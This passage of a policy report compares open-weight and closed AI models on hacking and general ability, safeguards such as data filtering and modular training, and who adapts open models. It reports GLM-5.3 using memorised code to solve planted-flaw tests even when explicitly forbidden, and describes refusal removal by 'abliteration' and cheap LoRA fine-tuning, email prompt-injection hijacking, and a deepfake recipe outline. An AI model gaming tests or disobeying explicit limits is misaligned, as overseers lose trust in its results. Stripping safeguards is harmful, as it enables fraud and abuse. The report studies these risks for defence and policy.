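On CAISI's scale, a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the stronger model would complete about 91 per cent of the tasks on which the weaker one has an even chance. CAISI fitted its scale of general ability to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability. It matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, as it had in AISI's short tasks.

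Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models using its Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 illustrates how much the estimated lag depends on the meaning of "clearly". Released on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). If the scores were exact, Kimi would have been at least five months behind at release. But the interval around its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch's researchers allow for this uncertainty by resampling the benchmark results many times, and they count an open model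 as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would rise to six months.

Epoch's daily average also includes the weeks when no better open model comes out and the lag grows by a day each day. AISI compares only release dates, so it measures each open model's lag at its shortest.

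| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
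| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | open models as a group | about 7 months |

Another group, Lyptus Research, compared models by how long the hacking tasks they can complete would take a person, and put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. All these figures are well under a year, but they differ enough to matter to someone planning a defence.

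### Why the answer depends on the test

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show part of the reason. The last column gives the best score among Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all closed US models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Repairing faults in real programs (public) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
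| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code (public) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Nearly every leading model now passes the mathematics test, so it can't show whether open models lag behind closed ones. The program-rewriting test is harder, and CAISI has kept it private, so developers can't have trained on it. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Epoch's researchers report that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. They add that closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. For both reasons, they think their estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

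The measured lag may overstate how far open models trail closed ones for someone choosing a model to misuse. AISI and CAISI switched off the filters and monitoring around closed models to measure their maximum capabilities, but customers get those models with the filters on. A criminal may therefore prefer an open model even before it has caught up.

The open models also cost less to run in AISI's tests. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repetition only helps with steps that the model sometimes manages, and V4-Pro was the weakest of the four. A health service benefits from the same prices, and most of its uses for a model don't involve building attacks. If the general lag is four to six months, a health service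 with the right hardware gives up about half a year of progress by choosing an open model. One that can afford only a single consumer graphics card gives up more, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card matched the leading models of up to a year earlier.

### Later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, the model behind the July 2026 dispute, was well behind the best American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack once in ten tries, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. In tests on 41 flaws in the code that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary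 programs, the most serious outcome. The strongest models gained that ability on 20 flaws on average.

Even with one success in ten, K3 can take over a small, badly defended network without human help once someone has given it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a separate test by a company that specialises in such evaluations. K3 solved several demanding short tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

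The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. A model distilled from a closed one would learn most about the subjects the closed model discusses freely. That would fit the pattern, but neither institute tested this explanation.

GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Estimates of how far it lags behind closed models range from nothing to seven months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but was behind both at building attacks. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index, which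 draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds attacks.

Anthropic's results were closer to Z.ai's. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's code in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3. Anthropic has a stake in the debate over open models, so its choice of tests deserves some caution. But the result gives its own model little advantage, and it is on the same benchmark that the two government institutes use.

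Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a different test, in which the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training and could compare it with the altered version. It repeatedly did this even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

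Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so this doesn't show that the lag is larger than it looks. But a high score on well-known programs may be a poor guide to how a model will do on a company's private software, which no model has memorised. The disobedience also matters to honest users, such as a health service that needs a model to leave some records alone when told to.

### What trained refusals are worth

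CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals as an ordinary user would encounter them. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack step by step without stating a bad purpose. In biology, its refusals were weaker than those of American models but stronger than those of the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

CAISI tested no altered versions of the models, so these results cover only the misuse that takes the least effort. People who have a model's weights can also remove its trained refusals.

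Safeguards against hijacking last better. An assistant that reads email, for example, may come across a message instructing it to send private files to a stranger. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2, though it was hijacked sooner than closed US models when an automated system kept generating new attacks. A health service would have good reason to keep this safeguard because it protects the service's patients.

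Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success. *Deep Ignorance* reports in its abstract that earlier methods applied after a model's main training rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step is one small adjustment of the model's weights, and an ordinary fine-tuning run can have thousands.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could protect an open-weight model by removing dangerous text before training, so that the model never learned it. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models. They built a multi-stage filter to find writing on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They then trained models of about seven billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered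 text and some on the unfiltered text, so they could attribute any difference to the filter.

The filtered models scored poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but did as well as the other models on general tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text. For comparison, Jacaranda Health used 322 million tokens to teach Llama 2 Kiswahili. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that an attacker would need a serious training project and a large collection of specialised text.

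Stephen Casper of AISI, one of the researchers, said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That claim is too strong, because the paper also reports that a filtered model can use dangerous information supplied with a question, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents can still get help understanding them, and better models will give better help. Filtering therefore works better when the information is hard to find than when anyone can download the papers and the main obstacle is understanding them.

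The experiments also used models that are very small by current standards. A model with a hundred times as many weights learns more from each passage, so a filter that misses one document in a thousand might leave enough for it to learn the material the filter was meant to remove. The tests measured knowledge, mostly with exam-style questions, rather than the ability to carry out laboratory work.

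Evidence is less encouraging for open models that learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of text, which biologists use to study and design molecules. As a precaution, their developers leave data on dangerous pathogens out of the training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes research on how well this filtering protects models such as Evo 2. Scale AI, which took part, reports that harmful knowledge may persist despite the filter and that people can recover it with common techniques. A separate UK AISI assessment of open protein models, published in October 2026, found that filtering removed the unwanted ability and spared the rest, but that this protection would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

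These findings don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the models learn different things. A language model that has never read about a laboratory method can't easily work it out from other prose. A model of biological sequences learns patterns that many organisms share, so it may use the data it was trained on to infer some of what its developer left out. If so, a developer would have to show that filtering lasts for each type of model and each subject.

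Filtering training data is probably a poor way to keep a model from learning to hack. A model finds flaws in software by understanding software, and removing that understanding would also remove its ability to write and repair programs. Developers can filter out a narrow body of knowledge about biological weapons without losing ordinary biology, which may be why most of the work so far has been on biology.

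### Training a dangerous ability as a separate part

Filtering also requires the developer to decide what to leave out before spending millions on training, and it gives all users, including vaccine researchers, the same model without the omitted knowledge. In modular training, the developer keeps the dangerous material but trains the model to store what it learns from that material in a separate group of weights. The developer can then publish the model without those weights and give the complete version to approved users. In the statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei called recent research on this approach by Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company, one of several possibly promising ways to make open models safer, but he gave no results.

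An earlier paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), explains how one version works. During training, a program compares each of the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Normally it can adjust any weight. In this method, when the developer has labelled the text as belonging to the dangerous subject, the program adjusts only the weights set aside for that subject. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

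Modular training handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it. In modular training, the weights set aside for the subject already handle that sort of text well, so an unlabelled document tends to reinforce them instead of spreading its content through the rest of the model. The researchers tested this by removing biology from small models trained on Wikipedia. With imperfect labels, modular training removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after a common method for making a finished model forget.

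The sevenfold improvement is over a weak starting point, and it comes from a model trained on Wikipedia that is far smaller than Kimi K3. People can also get around the published part's missing knowledge by supplying it in their questions, as they can with a filtered model. The complete version has to stay closed, and an approved user could still leak it.

### Testing the worst case before release

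Developers usually test a model in the form in which they will offer it, which makes sense for a closed model because customers can't change it much. Tests of an open model need to measure how dangerous someone could make it after downloading it. OpenAI tried to do this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its own model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined and well-funded attacker might, and then measured its capabilities.

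Even the altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety rules. Compared with open-weight models that people could already download, the altered gpt-oss might have added slightly to what was available in biology, but it didn't substantially raise the limit of what open models could do. OpenAI gave these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

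The second comparison measures marginal risk, which can look small at every release while the total risk keeps growing. The first avoids that problem by setting a fixed limit. Both depend on how hard the company tries. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than almost any attacker, which makes its result more convincing than a small firm's quick check. But it had a commercial interest in a low figure, and attackers can use methods and tools that nobody had in 2025.

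Worst-case testing also shows whether a defence works. A developer who claims that filtering protects a model can train the filtered model on the missing subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and publish how much training it took to restore the knowledge. AISI and CAISI could ask for this figure instead of a count of refusals.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

All of these tests measure models, but the harm would come from people using them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is the only randomised trial so far of whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work relevant to biological threats. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for a series of tasks that together represented a longer piece of work with viruses.

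Among the people with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the difference is about four people against five. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to 6 points in favour of the models. A 6-point advantage would mean that models nearly doubled the success rate.

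The separate tasks give a little more information, because more people completed them. When the researchers pooled these results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the data can't exclude a small disadvantage. A beginner can read perfect instructions and still contaminate a sample, and the result supports what Kapoor and colleagues suspected in 2024, that information isn't a beginner's main obstacle.

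The participants worked in the summer of 2025, so the trial doesn't show how much current models would help. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models early that summer, scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, passed that score in April 2026. Closed models had advanced much further by then. The index doesn't measure how well a model coaches someone through a failed experiment, and general progress may not help much with poor manual skills. Models that can identify what went wrong from a photograph of a dish might help a good deal. Only another trial can show how much current models help, and trials take months to plan and run, so their results will always lag behind the models in use.

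The trial also tested beginners. A trained biologist has fewer practical problems and might gain more from a model that fills gaps in specialised knowledge, or might gain less because they could have found the answer without it.

### Whether defences get in the way of local adaptation

Because communities and attackers both use fine-tuning, a defence that made a model resist all retraining would also stop the health service from adapting it. Filtering and modular training have less of this problem because they remove a subject and leave the rest of the model as easy to train as before. The service can still teach a filtered model how local families speak about death, since this doesn't involve anything the filter removed.

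Some communities will need the missing knowledge. A regional laboratory that tracks livestock outbreaks, for example, might want a model that knows a lot about dangerous viruses. It could supply documents with each question, which works as well for the laboratory as for an attacker. It could also retrain the model, but it would meet the same resistance of 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues count that resistance as a success, though it would hinder the laboratory. Modular training would suit the laboratory better if the developer agreed to provide the complete version, but the laboratory would then depend again on a distant company's permission.

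How much else a filter removes depends on who writes it. A developer that removed everything about suicide, drugs or sexual health would produce a model useless for some of the health service's hardest conversations. Communities disagree about these subjects much more than about biological weapons. The service could fill the gaps with its own documents only if it knew what was missing, which is a reason for developers to list what they filtered out even when they can't publish the data.

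None of these studies measured whether a defence makes a model harder to adapt to local values. *Deep Ignorance* measured general ability and resistance to attack, and *Beyond Data Filtering* compared what a model forgot with what it kept. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on the Community Alignment data from five countries, then asking people in those countries which answers they prefer. If people rated the two equally, developers could filter dangerous biology out of open models' training data without making the models harder for most communities to adapt.

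## Records of who adapts open models, and for what

Communities can adapt open models, at least in experiments. To find out what people do in practice, researchers have mostly studied Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open-weight models. Anyone who modifies a model can upload the result there and name the original model, and the site counts downloads. These records list a huge number of adaptations, many of them purely technical, but include very little information about whose values went into them.

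### Many derivatives, few parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these entries to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. The trees contain four kinds of derivative. A fine-tune is a model with further training, and an adapter is a small file of changes, such as LoRA produces. A quantised copy stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. A merge combines several models. The distinction matters here because nobody quantises a model to change its values. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations, but of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes.

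Across the whole site, uploaders had recorded 191,072 fine-tuning links, about one for every ten models. The true number is higher, because uploaders don't have to name the model they fine-tuned.

Laufer and colleagues don't report how many base models these fine-tunes descend from, but their figures allow an estimate of how concentrated the parentage is. They counted 119.8 million pairs of "siblings", meaning two fine-tunes of the same parent. The chance that two fine-tunes picked at random are siblings is therefore

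119.8 million ÷ (191,072 × 191,071 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.0066, or about 1 in 152

The chance would be the same if 152 parents had equal numbers of children, but in reality a few have thousands and many have one. Tracing each line back to its original model would give an even smaller number, because about a fifth of the fine-tunes (40,922) were made from another fine-tune. The researchers also treated different sizes of the same developer's model as separate families, so the number of companies behind most derivatives is smaller still.

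*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted new derivatives with more than five downloads, excluding copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own machines. The share of new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent.

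Counts of derivative models vary with the definition used. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Hugging Face's August count, as quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen that same month, according to Fortune (2026).

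This concentration weakens the argument from error correction, since a flaw in the Qwen family can turn up in most new derivatives.

### What China's share measures

Published figures for China's share of open models run from 10 to 73 per cent, depending on what researchers counted and when.

| What researchers counted | Period | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of leading language models | November 2023 | 10% |
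| New derivatives of leading language models | February 2026 | 70% |
| All downloads of leading language models | to March 2025 | 29% |
| All downloads of leading language models | to March 2026 | 56% |
| Text processed by the most-used open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% |
| Downloads of every kind of model created in the past year | August 2025 | 17% |

The last row comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Lambert and Brand. Longpre and colleagues looked at 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators and text classifiers, and counted at most one download per user per day. Over half of the downloads in the last row were of models from individuals or online groups that the researchers did not assign to a country. Excluding those downloads raises China's share to about 40 per cent, close to the 41 per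 cent that Hugging Face published the following March without explaining its method.

By either method, China overtook the United States in 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use of cheap Chinese models can bring improvements that attract more users.

The share of derivatives depends on where the original model's developer has its headquarters, so a Brazilian hospital that fine-tunes Qwen adds to the Chinese total. These figures show that people elsewhere increasingly start from Chinese models, but not that adaptation itself has moved to China.

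### Who does the adapting

Individuals as well as large companies adapt open models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Much of the change began in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, when hobbyists started sharing small files that adapted it to particular artistic styles.

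A good part of the new activity is repackaging, which limits the encouragement that supporters of bottom-up alignment could take from it. Three groups that convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. They help people run models at home, which a community may need, but they leave the models' values for others to set. Quantised models made up 12.2 per cent of downloads in 2025, and models fine-tuned with parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA made up 8.8 per cent.

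Laufer and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models are more specialised than their parents and have fewer listed languages, with the change running overwhelmingly towards English. Uploaders listed English for more than three-quarters of the models that had any language listed, and Chinese, the second most common, for 4.4 per cent. If communities were mostly adapting models to local life, one might expect the derivatives to spread across many languages. Models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, so developers tend to change models in similar ways.

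Language is a rough indicator of local values. An English-only derivative might serve a parish in Ohio or a clinic in Lagos, and many people who fine-tune a model never fill in the language field. Hugging Face reports that people use models and datasets most in the regions that produced them, which suggests that local language and needs influence what people choose. Still, the drift towards English is the opposite of what we would probably see if many communities were adapting models to their own cultures.

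The same records show that derivatives do not always keep the original developer's rules. In about 15 per cent of recorded cases, a derivative had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence forbids sexually explicit uses, but derivatives of Gemma often have a licence without that rule. Laufer and colleagues think that some of these changes may break the original terms, and that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement.

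### What people use open models for

Most downloads are of models too small to hold much of a conversation. Longpre and colleagues put the median size of downloaded models at 406 million weights in 2025. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads among those that declare a size, and models above 100 billion for about 1 per cent. Hugging Face describes models of a few hundred million weights being used for search, tagging and document processing. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detected explicit images. Such a model applies somebody's standard of what counts as explicit, but people don't use it to answer questions about religion or euthanasia.

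Lambert and Brand excluded such tools and still found that models under 10 billion weights made up about three-quarters of downloads. They warn that automated software tests inflate the download counts of small models. Download counts can also understate use, because a hospital that downloads a model once and serves 10,000 patients counts the same as a student who tries it and deletes it.

Records of conversations would be more informative. The best-known come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, found that role-play took up more than half of the text that open models handled. Role-play here includes interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. Programming came second.

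Tokens measure the amount of text, not the number of people. A long story can use far more tokens than a short question, especially since each new message usually resends the earlier conversation. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter an unreliable guide to open models in general, because its selection and customers are limited and its figures favour models that are hard to access elsewhere. OpenRouter's figures also exclude everyone who runs a model at home. Developers can't monitor those users, and the models don't need an internet connection (WYSU, 2026).

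With those reservations, the traffic suggests that people value open models more often for personal freedom than for collective self-government. Someone writing a violent story, for example, may want looser limits than a closed provider allows, and doesn't need a community to agree on them. That freedom has some value, but it isn't what Tang or Varshney had in mind.

### Derivatives without refusals

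Some people adapt open models to stop them from refusing requests. A common technique, "abliteration", finds the pattern inside a model that produces refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched more widely and found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold one or more models). His search terms included "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "unsafe", but also "roleplay", so some of the models may be ordinary storytelling models with their refusals intact. He would also have missed altered models whose makers didn't advertise the changes. The study covers only language models, so it leaves out the altered image generators that people use for deepfakes.

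He then tested 20 of the modified models on harmful requests, such as asking for election disinformation or help with a crime. On average, they complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as models several times their size.

The 8,608 repositories of these derivatives equal only about 0.4 per cent of the two million models on Hugging Face. Even if each were a separate fine-tune, they would amount to less than 5 per cent of the fine-tuning links that Laufer and colleagues counted that summer. Some must be copies, because more than half are in a packaging format designed for home computers. The top 5 per cent of suppliers account for over 60 per cent of downloads. However, the number of uploads is a poor measure of harm, because everyone who wants such a model can use the same effective one.

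The number also doesn't show why people want uncensored models. The relative who asks how much morphine is too much, a novelist and a security researcher might all turn to one because the ordinary model refused to help. Others want help with fraud. Removing refusals for everyone is also different from deciding which refusals suit a particular place. If a health service removed them all, its model would answer a suicidal patient's question about lethal doses as readily as a nurse's.

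### The share that nobody has measured

None of these studies measured what share of adaptation expresses a community's considered values, and nobody else appears to have done so. Measuring it would require a definition. A reasonable one is that an identifiable group of people used some procedure to decide how the model should behave, and the model was then trained or instructed accordingly. Most fine-tunes for programming or a company's paperwork would not qualify because they involved no such procedure, though their makers may be happy with them.

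The existing records couldn't support such a count. About a third of the models have no "model card", the page on which a developer describes a model. When both a parent and its derivative have one, the parent's is roughly twice as long on average. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated, and those cards won't mention whether a community met to discuss the model.

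Researchers could instead draw a random sample of fine-tunes and survey the people who made them. If 10 out of 1,000 met the definition, the true share would probably lie between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, precise enough to distinguish a rare practice from a common one. They would also need to weight the answers by use, since one model adopted by a national health system could matter more than thousands that nobody uses.

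### Three deliberate attempts

Some public institutions have built models for their own populations. Switzerland's Apertus, Taiwan's TAIDE and South-East Asia's SEA-LION are among the best known. Experts or officials made most of the decisions in each case.

The Apertus team trained its own base models, the largest with 70 billion weights, so it could choose what to leave out of the training data. An organisation that starts from someone else's model can't do that. The team drafted the Swiss charter itself, and the residents it later surveyed didn't choose among rival versions.

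Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council started TAIDE, short for Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, in 2023. Its researchers further trained American open-weight models, first Llama and later Gemma, on Taiwanese text in traditional Chinese characters. The aim was partly political, because much of the Chinese text on the internet comes from the mainland and reflects its vocabulary and official views. But the project's own benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade essay and letter writing, summarising, and translation between Chinese and English, so a model could score well without reflecting Taiwanese views.

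SEA-LION comes from AI Singapore, a government-funded programme that trained the first models from scratch in 2023, with three and seven billion weights. Later versions build on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. AI Singapore has done more than TAIDE to test cultural fit. Its test suite, SEA-HELM, covers several of the region's languages. It includes Kalahi, a set of 150 prompts that Filipino speakers wrote about situations in Filipino life. An answer is good if a Filipino would find it natural and helpful. The health service wants to know something similar about its own patients.

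| | Apertus | TAIDE | SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | University researchers | A government council and the researchers it funded | A government-funded programme in Singapore, with regional partners |
| What they trained | Their own base models | Llama, then Gemma | Small models of their own, then Llama, Gemma and Qwen |
| How they tested fit | A survey on the charter, and another model's scores for following it | Office tasks in traditional Chinese | Language and culture tests, some written by local speakers |

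SEA-LION, which is developed in Singapore, raises the question of authority most sharply. Filipinos and Burmese have no vote there, and its developers may know their languages well without having any mandate from them. People in those countries can, however, adapt the weights themselves. Open release let the Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat build their national Sahabat-AI models partly on SEA-LION, a regional model.

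Good figures for the use of these three models are hard to find. None of them appears in Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class. That threshold is high, since the tenth-ranked model among those with 7 to 9 billion weights had 30.2 million downloads. A public service can also reach many people through a website without adding to the download count. But TAIDE and SEA-LION compete with general models that already write fluent Chinese or Indonesian, and residents will probably use whichever assistant is already on their phones.

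### Values that come with the base model

A group that starts from another developer's model also has to find out what that model won't discuss. The values Chinese law imposes on generative AI show up even in models run outside China. In 2025, CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so filters on DeepSeek's website couldn't have affected the results. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with.

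In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity tried to train the censorship out of DeepSeek's R1. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company gathered some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, then trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new model answered these questions freely and was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original.

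Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). They wrote the openings of the model's answers to lead it to name topics it avoided, rather than listing sensitive questions themselves, and then checked whether it refused those topics. At full precision, the retrained model gave few refusals in line with the Chinese government's position, but these refusals returned when the researchers quantised it.

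That result comes from one model and one kind of compression, but it matters because many people download quantised copies. Even if a community removed a behaviour and tested the model carefully before publishing it, someone who compressed it to fit on a laptop might bring the behaviour back without noticing. Anyone who adapts a model should therefore test the version that people will run.

R1 1776 shows that outsiders can change values that a government imposed on an open model, which no customer of a closed Chinese service could do. But Perplexity, a company in San Francisco, chose the topics and approved the answers. People in Taiwan or Hong Kong, whose history was among the disputed subjects, got the model that Perplexity considered factual.

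Starting from an American model doesn't guarantee independence either. In October 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a model built on Meta's Llama 2. Users found that its answers gave Xi Jinping as their country's leader and the mainland's National Day as their own, and the academy withdrew it within days. The researchers had fine-tuned the model partly on instruction data from mainland China. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning can set a model's opinions even when nobody intends it to.

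Direct political questions are also the easy case, because a refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre is obvious. A health service would have more trouble noticing that a model's answers slightly favoured letting the eldest son decide about his mother's treatment, or keeping her prognosis from her. It has no list of 300 topics to work from, so it would have to look for such leanings with families and clinicians who know what a good answer sounds like.

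### What it costs to adapt a large model

The memory needed to hold a model is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight to give bytes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at 4 bits each it needs

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The published files are somewhat larger, at about 1.56 terabytes. A good consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 44 such cards.

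Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Ordinary fine-tuning stores a correction for every weight, plus running averages of past corrections. Engineers commonly allow about 16 bytes per weight in total. The figures below exclude memory for the text the model is processing.

| Model | Weights | Memory to hold it at 4 bits | Memory to retrain every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median download in 2025 | 0.4 billion | 0.2 GB | 6.5 GB |
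| Typical small chat model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| Larger Apertus model | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 1.4 TB | 45 TB |

An Nvidia GB300 processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so retraining all of Kimi K3 would take at least 156 of them. Only large technology companies, national computing centres and a few well-funded start-ups can use that many at once. LoRA needs far fewer because the original weights can stay compressed during training. In principle, it could adapt the model on something like the eight processors needed to run it. A health service would also need eight running day and night to use the adapted model. If each cost $5 an hour to rent, that would come to about $350,000 a year, plus the pay of people who know how to operate them.

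A regional health authority might find that money, but a patients' association or a small language community almost certainly couldn't. They could instead use a company that sells fine-tuning by the job. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, offers a service called Tinker that does this entirely with open-weight models. The customer again depends on a supplier, but this supplier is easier to replace than the owner of a closed model because other companies can host the same weights.

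For models of up to about 70 billion weights, computing is no longer the main expense. Sokhansanj cites a team that used LoRA to strip most of the safety training from a model of that size for under $200, using 2024 technology. Training a model to follow a region's norms on end-of-life care might need no more computing than that, but it takes more preparation. Someone removing refusals can reuse a public recipe, while a health service has to bring families, nurses and religious leaders together, settle what they want, write hundreds of example conversations and have people judge the results.

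A community that adapts an open model may also have to repeat the training often. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, and TAIDE and SEA-LION have each moved to new base models several times in about two years. The fine-tuned weights don't carry over to a different base model, but the community can reuse its example conversations and tests, so a community with little money would do well to spend most of it on those.

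## Records of harm done with open and closed models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined online guides and model descriptions for making models that produce pictures of a particular woman. According to these, a person needs about 20 photographs of her, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and perhaps 15 minutes, and usually uses a fine-tuning method called LoRA. A health service may need months of meetings before it can adapt a model well.

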